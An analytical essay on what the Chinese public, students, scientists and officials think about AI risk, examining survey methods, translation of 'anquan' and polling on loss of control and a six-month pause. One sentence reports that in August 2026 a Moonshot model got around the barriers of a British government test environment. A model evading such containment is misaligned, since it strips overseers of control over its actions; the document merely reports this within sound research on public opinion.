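# What the Chinese Public and Elites Think about AI Risk, and Why So Little Polling Exists

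## The Chinese public, the elites and what they mean by AI safety

China and the United States build the world's most capable AI systems, and people in China are among the most optimistic about the technology. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?*. China's leaders sound more worried. Xi Jinping, the country's president and head of the Chinese Communist Party, has told senior Party members that AI must not "spiral out of control".

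The danger Xi named is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Almost no survey has asked the Chinese public about it. In the US, the polling firm Public First asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity in a mid-September 2026 poll for the news site Politico. Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a Chinese-language item from the Russian state agency, reports that about 78% of respondents saw at least some risk and 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced systems. KPMG's figure can't substitute for such a question, because KPMG asked respondents to weigh everything good about AI against everything bad and let them decide what to count. Someone who has never thought about loss of control and someone who gives it a one-in-twenty chance can both answer that the benefits are greater.

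*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, suggests that the optimism comes from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Much of that is plausible. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and most of the leading chatbots are free. But The Star also reported that censors had removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and that state media had likened taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. The optimism may be real, but it may also partly reflect what people are allowed to read and say.

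### Whose opinion?

Headlines about what "China" thinks conflate at least six groups: the general public, students, scientists, the heads of AI companies, policy advisers and Party leaders. The elites are leading scientists, company heads, advisers and senior officials. The views of students at top universities are interesting because these students may one day join the elites. But they are young, well educated and easy for researchers to reach, and they don't represent the general population or the people who run the country now.

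The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) treats the public and the elites as one group. It reports that for many in China, doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western. That may well be true of ordinary people, though it would take a survey to know, but it is not true of some of the country's most eminent scientists. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the warnings of Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2023 Yao co-wrote a paper that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI. Scientists also disagree with each other. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety, while Wen Gao, a Peking University dean who has lectured the Party's Politburo on AI, called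 artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) a distant possibility.

Company heads' views are harder to gauge because they say so little in public. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate, so their silence is weaker evidence of indifference than an American executive's would be. The little that has leaked suggests that founders and officials imagine different futures, even though both want more AI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of an investor meeting which revealed that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi, by contrast, sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries.

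Chinese leaders' views on AI risk may differ from their advisers', but foreigners can easily confuse the two because they mostly hear from advisers. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. They judged that the experts behind it were genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international talks.

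The groups influence one another. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the views scientists express in speeches to Chinese audiences are among the most prominent a moderately interested layperson will hear. Stern words from leaders about AI may calm the public rather than alarm it. Some parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because the government would never permit harmful ones.

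### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and readers can only tell which is meant from context. When applied to AI, it can therefore refer to anything from preventing human extinction to censorship. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, explained that AI safety is about human control over AI, while AI security is about matters such as content security and cybersecurity. "Content security" largely means keeping politically unwelcome material out of what people see.

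Translators disagree on whether to render the same Chinese phrase as "security" or "safety" requirements. *zh-ai-community's China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, lists a February 2024 standard for chatbots and similar services as "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates the phrase in the title of a draft national standard as "Basic Safety Requirements". CSET says the draft is mainly meant to stop AI systems from generating content the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power, though an English reader might expect rules about dangerous machines under that title.

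If an American pollster writes "How worried are you about AI safety?", with runaway systems in mind, a translator may turn it into a question about *rengong zhineng anquan*. A woman in Chengdu might answer "very worried" because a phone scammer using a cloned voice nearly talked her mother out of her savings. The pollster would then wrongly count her as fearing loss of control. The usual check, in which a second translator puts the question back into English, wouldn't catch the mistake, because "AI safety" is a good translation of the Chinese. The pollster could avoid the problem by describing the event instead, for instance by asking whether AI systems might one day act in ways that nobody can stop.

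The surrounding text can sometimes clarify what a document means by "AI safety", but survey respondents have no such context. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." It follows food, drugs and biosafety in a passage on public security, and the document mentions AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though exactly which ones remained unclear.

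Translation can also make a Chinese text sound more alarmed than it is. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compared the Chinese and official English versions of a 2023 State Council document on humanity's future. The English version uses "existential issue" where the Chinese adjective, *xianshi*, means only "actual" or "realistic". The usual Chinese term for existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future) is *shengcun fengxian*, and Gittings found it mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. Poll respondents would probably never have encountered this imported specialist term.

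### Three kinds of risk

Respondents and officials who worry about AI may be worrying about different things. Everyday harms include fraud, leaks of personal data and lost jobs, which people know from their own lives or their neighbours'. Threats to political stability endanger the Party's rule, for example through AI that spreads criticism of it or unemployment that leads to protest. People know the third kind of risk, loss of control or extinction, mostly from argument, although the first small incidents have occurred. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got around the barriers of a British government test environment.

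Evidence about one kind of risk is poor evidence about another. A rise in fear of unemployment doesn't show that people fear extinction. Strict rules for chatbots don't prove that officials fear AI escaping human control, since most of those rules came from worry about political content. The China Media Project's *how china sees ai safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's idea of AI safety fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

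Official lists make it easy to mix different kinds of AI risk. CSET counted more than 30 risks in one Chinese standard for generative AI, with algorithmic bias, privacy breaches and copyright infringement alongside guidelines for answering questions about China's political system. *TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which a national standards committee issued as guidance in September 2026, sorts risks by whether they arise in the AI system itself, in its use, or in its wider effects. This arrangement is sensible for engineers but doesn't help much in finding out whether Chinese officials fear unrest or extinction.

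Some worries belong to two kinds at once. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes fear of unemployment spreading from ordinary people to policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, to high-level officials. The Party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety itself. A clerk who fears losing a salary and an official who fears unrest among laid-off clerks are both "concerned about AI and jobs", but a survey of clerks would capture only the first concern, and both drive policy.

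### Samples and panels

A representative sample is a group of respondents selected so that their answers reflect those of a whole population. In the simplest case, every adult has the same chance of selection. Researchers can then calculate the margin of error, which is how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance alone. For a question that splits people about evenly, and a random sample of 1,000, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way, and quadrupling the sample would halve it.

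An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, often for a small reward. Panels are quick and cheap, but their members are usually more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole. In China, that leaves out many of the people whose experience of AI differs most from a Shanghai office worker's. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of adults are the kind of people who might join a panel and 75% of them are optimistic about AI, while only 45% of the other adults are. Then 66% of all adults are optimistic, but the panel result would be about 75%. A larger sample would reduce random error but still leave out the same people, so the result would stay near 75% even with a hundred thousand respondents.

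Researchers try to correct for this by matching the panel to the census on age, sex and region. This helps only partly, because a sixty-year-old farmer who fills in online questionnaires for reward points is not typical of sixty-year-old farmers. Xinhua's statement that 69% of "Chinese people" see more benefit than risk in AI is a claim about the whole population, so its reliability depends on how well the sample represents that population.

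### Who makes AI policy

The Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the party-state, make AI policy at several levels. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is Sheehan's guide to these institutions, written after Xi and President Trump met in May 2026 and their governments agreed to start talks on AI. The Party holds real power at every level, through reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of how these institutions compete for authority.

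| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Party leadership (the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the Party commissions) | Gives political direction and approval |
| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues the major development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; runs the registration and testing of models |
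| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries, in a role that was never made public |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on the long-run course of the science; funds major projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, technical standards and much of the testing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy |

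The CAC is the most important body for interpreting official talk of *anquan*. Sheehan describes it as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whereas the China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Both accounts make it a Party body. For most of the past five years it concentrated on political content, but in roughly the last two it has also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records that the standards committee wrote Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. The CAC therefore now oversees both the censorship of chatbots and the official guidance on loss of control.

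Expert advisers are close to these bodies but not part of them. Academics fill the government's advisory committees and help officials develop policy, a role that company executives more often play in the American debate. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, speaks for China's AI safety community abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the country's early AI regulations to academics, bureaucrats and journalists, so concerns from outside the bureaucracy have at least one route into policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated the previous version of the safety framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. That description is fair, so the framework is not evidence of public opinion, and attributing its views to the Politburo would require further evidence.

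### Why outsiders argue about it

Claims about Chinese opinion matter a lot in the American debate over whether to slow AI down. Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does too, and China won't. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

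Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that official reactions overwhelmingly targeted the way Amodei and others talk about China and said little about the slowdown itself. That month's reactions therefore gave less support than they seemed to for the premise that China won't slow down. In the wider technical and policy community, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether the plan could work. Some influential policy people told them in conversation that concern about advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors) was growing, and that there was interest in slowing it.

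Those conversations are only weak support for the hope that China would join in restraint, and Sheehan and Zhuang are clear that the community is in no way embracing the idea. The conversations are still better evidence than a Global Times editorial. Public optimism is weaker evidence than either. KPMG's 69% is the share of respondents who think AI does more good than harm, and someone who thinks that might welcome a slowdown or oppose one.

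## International polls that include China

The 69% figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Academics at the University of Melbourne led the design, fieldwork and analysis, and KPMG helped pay for it. The Star called it a KPMG survey. The magazine Asterisk credited it to the University of Queensland, an easy mistake because Gillespie's team published the previous round, from 2022, with Queensland.

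Another popular figure, that more than 85% of people in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, is usually attributed to Stanford University, which took it from the market research company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from the university's institute for human-centred AI, also reprints results from the Melbourne survey. An article that cites KPMG, Ipsos and the AI Index may therefore draw on only two surveys.

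| | Melbourne survey | Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | KPMG and the university | Ipsos runs it as its own annual survey |
| Fieldwork | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 21 March to 4 April 2025 |
| Sample | 1,001 to 1,098 people in each country, including mainland China | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, probably not counting China |
| Recruitment | Online panels from the company Dynata | Online |
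| Question | "how do the benefits of AI [specific application] compare to the risks?" | Agree or disagree: AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks" |
| Positive in China | 69% | About 87% |
| Positive in the US | 35% | Under 45% |

### What the Melbourne team asked

Chinese optimism in this survey was widespread but mild. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, and Gillespie and colleagues counted the top three points as positive, starting with "Benefits slightly outweigh the risks". The average Chinese answer was 5.1, close to "slightly", and the average American answer was 3.7, a little below an even balance. According to a summary of the Chinese results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, which leaves about a fifth who saw an even balance.

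The words in brackets in the question matter a lot, but neither The Star nor Xinhua mentions them. The Melbourne team randomly assigned each respondent to one of four topics: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. The 69% combines all four. If the groups were about equal, only a quarter of the Chinese respondents were considering AI in general, while another quarter were considering software that helps doctors diagnose cancer. Xinhua also called the survey "recent" in September 2026, more than a year and a half after the fieldwork ended.

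Nigeria ranked above China as the most optimistic country, at 74%, and Egypt (61%) and India (55%) were also far above the United States. Half the respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits were greater, compared with 38% in advanced ones. That 12-point difference makes up part of the 34-point gap between China and the US. The rest is because China is 19 points above the average for its group and the US is three below the average for its own. Political control might account for some of China's extra 19 points, but it can't be the whole explanation for the optimism, because Nigeria and India are also optimistic and have a much freer press.

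### The Ipsos series

In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. By 2024 the share was 83%, compared with 39% in the US, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. The 2026 edition reports that China's share rose nine points between 2022 and 2025, which implies about 87% in 2025. Over the same period, the share also rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, both from much lower levels.

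Stanford HAI warns that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for the 2025 figure but may not have included it in its own published reports. Stanford also describes a survey of 30 countries, but its charts show 31. China was probably the extra country, in which case the published total of 23,216 respondents excludes the Chinese sample. This makes the 2025 figure harder to check than the Melbourne one, though not necessarily wrong.

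Newer results are similar. Ipsos (2026) reports that 77% of people in China expect greater use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65% in India, and that most Chinese consumers still believe the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The trends are less certain than the levels. In Ipsos's polls, the global share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. Gillespie and colleagues found that, over the same two years, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41% across the 17 countries they had surveyed twice. In China, the Ipsos share rose by five points while the Melbourne average fell from 5.4 to 5.2. The most likely explanation is that the two questions measure different things. A product's "drawbacks" might be a clumsy chatbot or a monthly fee, whereas "risks" sounds more serious.

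In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. They still conclude that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the US and Britain. That seems right to me as a comparison of overall levels, but year-to-year changes of two or three points deserve little attention.

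In the Melbourne data, the average level of worry about AI rose in 16 of the 17 countries between 2022 and 2024 but fell in China, from 2.6 to 2.4.

### Two older polls

The 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducted for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 41% of respondents worldwide said "mostly help" and 30% "mostly harm", with more favourable views in Asia than in the West. Gallup relied mainly on telephone and face-to-face interviews, so online panels don't seem to explain the regional pattern.

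Kelley and colleagues, who worked at Google and Ipsos, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and first circulated the results in 2020. China was not one of the eight. The study is useful here mainly for a caution about method, which is that respondents on Indian survey panels are known to give answers that make them look good.

### The people whom online panels miss

Suppose a panel represents 70% of a country's adults, and 80% of those adults are positive about AI. They contribute 0.7 × 80 = 56 percentage points to the national share. The other 30% of adults could add anywhere from 0 points, if none are positive, to 30 points, if all are, so the true national share could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Narrowing that range requires knowing something about the adults the panel doesn't represent.

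The Melbourne sample gives a fair idea of who they are. In China, 76% of respondents had a university degree, though most Chinese adults have none. Only 1%, or about ten people, had no more than lower secondary schooling. Over-65s made up 10% of the sample instead of the expected 17%, and respondents were more urban than the population. Retired farmers and older factory workers are almost absent. Some 89% of respondents used AI at least every few months.

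The adults missing from these polls are probably less positive about AI. Across all 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, richer and university-educated people trusted AI more. Some of the missing adults may also have no view of AI, and "don't know" answers would lower the positive share without raising the worried share.

Gillespie and colleagues found that the pattern of differences between countries held after they controlled for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't learn much about hundreds of millions of people with little schooling from a sample of ten.

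Could the missing people account for the whole gap with the United States? Take the Melbourne figures at face value for the people the panels do represent, and ask how much less positive everyone else in China would have to be to bring the national share down to the American 35%. The answer is 34 points divided by the share of adults whom the panel misses:

| Share of Chinese adults the panel represents | How much less positive the rest would have to be |
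|---|---|
| 70% | 113 points, which is impossible |
| 50% | 68 points, so that only 1% of them were positive |
| 20% | 42.5 points, so that about 27% of them were positive |

Even in the last row, the gap within China would have to be larger than the gap between China and the US it is supposed to explain. A smaller gap within China seems more realistic. If the panel represents half of Chinese adults and the other half are 20 points less positive, the national share would be 59%, which is 10 points below the headline figure and 24 points above the American one. This comparison does not correct for the people American panels miss.

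### The habit of agreeing

The Ipsos wording is vulnerable to agreement bias (or acquiescence), which the Melbourne question avoids. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, out of politeness, haste or indifference. This bias is stronger in some countries than in others, and if it is strong in China, it inflates the 87%.

Fewer than half of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous, so fewer than half can be people who agree with every statement. Even if half were, they would account for only 50 of the 87 percentage points. The other 37 would have to come from the remaining half, so 74% of the people who actually considered the statement would have agreed with it. The Melbourne survey also provides some evidence against automatic agreement. In China, 63% of respondents agreed that AI regulation is needed, below the 70% average for all countries, whereas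 a population that agreed automatically would have scored above the average.

People in different countries do answer surveys differently, though. Ipsos found low excitement and low nervousness together in Japan, which may reflect a preference for mild answers as much as any view of AI. Some agreement bias probably does affect the Chinese figures. In 2024, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the US agreed with the Ipsos statement. The Melbourne survey, which began a few months later, asked people to compare benefits with risks, and 69% in China and 35% in the US said the benefits were greater. These shares were 14 points below the Ipsos figure in China but only four points below it in the US. A greater readiness to agree in China would produce that pattern, but so might the Melbourne survey's option to say that benefits and risks were balanced, or its focus on particular uses of AI.

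The comparison with the least agreement bias therefore puts the gap between China and the US at 34 points instead of 44. For random samples of 1,000, the margin of error on that gap would be about four points either way. The faults in these polls make China's optimism too uncertain to quote to the nearest percentage point, but even together they are too small to account for the whole gap. This assumes that respondents said what they thought, which they may not have done in a one-party state.

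### What the answers can show about catastrophe

Few of the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey are likely to have expected AI to cause a disaster. Only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, and someone who thought AI would probably kill most people within a few decades would be unlikely to say the benefits were greater. This inference is shaky for the respondents who were asked about hospital or recruitment software, because a person could approve of such software and still fear later AI systems.

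We can learn much less from the polls about people who think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, since these people can still say the benefits are greater. In the Chinese results, 69% said the benefits were greater and 67% were at least moderately concerned about negative outcomes. If both figures are shares of the same respondents, at least 36% held both views.

Some of the optimism may also depend on confidence in the government, like that of the parents who trusted it to keep harmful AI toys off the market. In China, 69% of respondents thought current rules and safeguards were adequate, compared with 29% in the US. If people lost that confidence, their answers about benefits and risks might change even if their view of the technology did not.

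Questions about trust are no better a substitute. Edelman, a public relations firm, regularly surveys trust in AI in China and other countries, and Chinese respondents again report far more trust than Americans. But Asterisk points out that "I trust AI" could mean trusting the technology, trusting its output, or trusting that it will bring opportunities too good to miss. The magazine also says people may agree that AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" because they fear being left behind. None of these interpretations involves a judgement about whether people will be able to control much more capable systems.

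Ipsos asks about "products and services", which keeps respondents' attention on current AI rather than systems that nobody has built yet. The World Risk Poll asked about the next 20 years, but it had respondents sum up all of AI's possible effects as "mostly help" or "mostly harm".

The Melbourne team asked about 13 particular dangers, including job loss, cyberattacks, misinformation, system failure and damage to the environment. Job loss was the top or joint top concern in China, whereas in most countries the top concern was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. The list did not include loss of control or extinction. The researchers had drawn it up partly from open-ended answers in pilot studies, which had respondents in Britain, the United States and Australia but none in China.

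## Surveys that ask Chinese respondents about advanced AI

One large survey has asked people in China about loss of control of AI, and the share who thought it likely was similar to that in the United States. In October and November 2024, Ipsos asked 23,721 online adults in 33 countries how likely various events were in the coming year for its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024). In China, 32% thought it likely that a "rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" would cause "significant havoc", and 61% thought it unlikely. In the US, 34% thought it likely and 46% unlikely.

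China and the US were two points apart on loss of control, compared with 34 points on the Melbourne question about benefits and risks. The gap on loss of control was small partly because more Americans gave no view (about 20%, versus 7% of Chinese respondents). Among those who gave a view, about 34% in China and 43% in the US said "likely".

Chinese respondents had seemed more worried in earlier rounds. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) put China well above the international average of 27% in the predictions for 2023. The Chinese figure a year later must have been about 48%, because Ipsos then recorded a 16-point fall to 32%. Over the same year as that fall, the share in China who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth also fell by 19 points, and the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12. The fall on AI therefore probably reflects respondents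 becoming less gloomy in general, or Ipsos reaching a different mix of people, rather than less worry about AI in particular.

Some people will call almost any disaster likely, and the asteroid question gives a rough idea of how many.

| | Rogue AI likely | Asteroid likely | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, late 2023 | About 48% | About 36% | 12 points |
| China, late 2024 | 32% | 17% | 15 points |
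| US, late 2024 | 34% | 19% | 15 points |

By this crude measure, Chinese worry about rogue AI didn't fall, and it matched American worry. The question also covered only the next twelve months, so someone who was sure that people would lose control of AI in 2035 should have answered "unlikely".

Ipsos doesn't seem to have repeated the question in China. Its *Predictions Survey 2026* (2025) covered only 30 countries, and China is missing from the country-by-country results reprinted by the marketing blog mr-branding (2025). Nobody appears to have published a newer survey in English or Chinese that asks Chinese respondents about loss of control or extinction, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. The latest known figure is two years old and predates the August 2026 incident with Moonshot's model.

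### Who answered the more detailed surveys

Students at China's two most prestigious universities have answered the fullest set of questions about advanced AI. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reports the answers of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. The survey ran on 18–20 April 2024 through Treehole, a pair of online platforms, one for each university, open only to current students. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. Paying this way kept out bots and stopped people from answering twice, but students had to give their WeChat IDs, which may have made some of them less frank.

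About 60% of the respondents were men. Corvino and Li had estimated the same proportion for the two universities, using departmental announcements and similar sources because neither publishes the figure. They therefore left the results unweighted. But the students chose to take part by clicking on a post. Those who were interested in AI, or who wanted the few yuan offered, were presumably more likely to click, and a margin of error calculated for a random sample would not capture that. Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to the wider population.

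Most of the questions came from American polls, which makes comparison easier, but some didn't translate well. "Transformative AI", which usually means future AI that changes society profoundly, became *qianyan rengong zhineng*, or "frontier AI". A student answering the survey could easily take that to mean the best chatbot available at the time.

Two older surveys come from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation founded by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The first, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), uses 1,032 valid questionnaires collected between May and July 2021, partly through a link shared with friends and contacts on WeChat. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences.

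The second survey, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), had 566 respondents. Of these, 92% already knew about "giant AI models" and 85% had used products based on them. They clearly did not represent "the Chinese public", as Henshall (2023) described them in a Time magazine profile of Zeng. The centre also reports its results to two decimal places, which is too precise for a sample of this size. It attributes one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

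### A six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Zeng's team had collected its 566 responses by 4 April. Zeng had signed the letter himself, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. If his position affected who responded, it probably attracted people who agreed with him, so it is unlikely to explain why support was low.

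Only 27.4% of those respondents supported the pause that the letter proposed. Another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models, 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% answered instead that a pause wouldn't be effective. A year later, 35.2% of the students Corvino and Li surveyed supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI systems, 43.3% opposed it, and 21% were neutral or unsure.

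The difference between 27% and 35% may not reflect a rise in support, because the two surveys offered different answers. Zeng's team let respondents say that they liked the idea of a pause but thought it hopeless, whereas Corvino and Li's students had to agree, disagree or stay neutral. Leaving out everyone who didn't take a side makes the surveys somewhat easier to compare, and allows a rough comparison with two American polls from 2023. One was by the polling company YouGov, and the other was by Rethink Priorities, a US research organisation that questioned 2,444 adults and weighted the answers to match the population.

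| Survey | For a pause | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, China, 2023 | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Corvino and Li, students in China, 2024 | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Rethink Priorities, US adults, 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, US adults, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% | 72–76% |

By this measure, Chinese support fell, although it had appeared to rise. I would not call this a trend, because one sample had many AI professionals and the other consisted entirely of students.

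Both Chinese samples were less supportive of a pause than American adults were. Some of that difference must come from who was surveyed. In Zeng's survey, 46% of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause, and respondents in psychology, medicine and the humanities favoured it more than those in AI and computer science. A sample of ordinary Chinese adults might therefore have shown more support.

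The American polls also told respondents about the open letter. YouGov said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, while Rethink Priorities said only that some had, and found less support. Corvino and Li's question, as published, doesn't mention the letter. They asked it a year after the letter came out, when no one had paused.

*Survey* was also posted on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked what justified the conclusion that the students were less concerned about AI's risks than people in the US and Europe. The reply was that other surveys in China had also found low concern, and that Corvino and Li had translated many of the Western questions to allow a direct comparison, though there was much less data from China. A follow-up comment still questioned how comparable the results were. Translation makes the wording roughly comparable, but the comparison is still between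 students at two elite universities and adults of all ages. A poll of students at Harvard and MIT would have been a better match.

Unlike the optimism polls, the student results show that optimism about AI is a poor guide to whether someone would accept a slowdown. About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm and 35% supported a pause, so at least 15% of all students held both views. They made up more than two-fifths of the pause's supporters.

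### Superhuman AI and extinction

Half of the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and 33% disagreed. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 67% of American adults thought this at least moderately likely. Tsinghua students said they knew more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence.

Far fewer students were worried that AI could threaten humanity. Corvino and Li asked how worried they were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". They report that 17.3% agreed this was possible and 63.7% disagreed. So at least 32% of all the students expected AI to overtake human intelligence but did not share this worry.

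YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought it "very likely" or "somewhat likely" that AI would cause human extinction. This isn't directly comparable to the 17% figure, which measures worry rather than perceived likelihood. A student who thought the risk was real but a century away might well say she wasn't worried. Rethink Priorities found lower American estimates than YouGov when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years.

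Respondents in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey seemed much more alarmed, with 68.4% saying that "strong AI" would pose an existential risk to humans. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as systems that match people at every task or surpass them in every respect. The question therefore took the existence of such systems as given, and someone who thought them impossible could still answer that they would be dangerous.

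That assumption explains only part of the difference from the student survey. If 68% of the half of students who expected superhuman AI also thought it would pose an existential risk, they would make up 34% of all the students, twice the 17% who reported the worry. The rest of the difference may arise because the samples differed, or because people can recognise a danger without worrying about it. Opinion may also have changed after ChatGPT made AI familiar, but these surveys can't show whether it did.

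In Zeng and Sun's survey, 77.1% of respondents thought people should develop strong AI. If nearly everyone answered both this question and the one about existential risk, at least 45% thought strong AI would pose such a risk but should still be developed. About 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans. Answers were similar among the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, of whom 72% saw an existential risk and 79% favoured development.

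Zeng and Sun also asked people to describe the risks in their own words. The most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Respondents also often mentioned unemployment and inequality, and some wrote of AI enslaving or destroying humanity. Because respondents raised loss of control themselves, their answers are better evidence that the idea was familiar to them than agreement with a survey statement would be. But many of them worked in AI or other sciences, and people without that background might not have mentioned it.

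Roughly 89% of the survey's participants expected strong AI to arrive at some point, however distant, and the most popular single answer was 2050. In Zeng and Sun's detailed analysis, the exact figure, 89.08%, is the total for all the dates that respondents could choose, up to and including "after 2120". Corvino and Li wrongly write that around 90% of participants thought strong AI would appear only "after 2120", and Zeng and Sun's own list of key findings gives much the same impression. Zeng and Sun also treat the figure as a sign that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones do, but a total that includes an open-ended last category can't show that.

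### A dozen answers per statement

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked people in China and Germany about losing control of AI and about AI destroying humanity, but only 60 of the participants were Chinese. They recruited through personal networks, and much of the Chinese sample came from one graduate student's friends, colleagues and family. Nearly nine in ten of the Chinese participants had a university degree, and 41 of the 60 were women.

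The questionnaire had 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, and each participant rated a random 15 of them. With 60 Chinese participants, each statement received about 13 Chinese ratings on average. Participants judged how likely each outcome was and how risky it would be for them. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Risk, China | Risk, Germany |
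|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 | 7 | 70 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | 14 | −21 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 7 | 39 | 40 | 15 |

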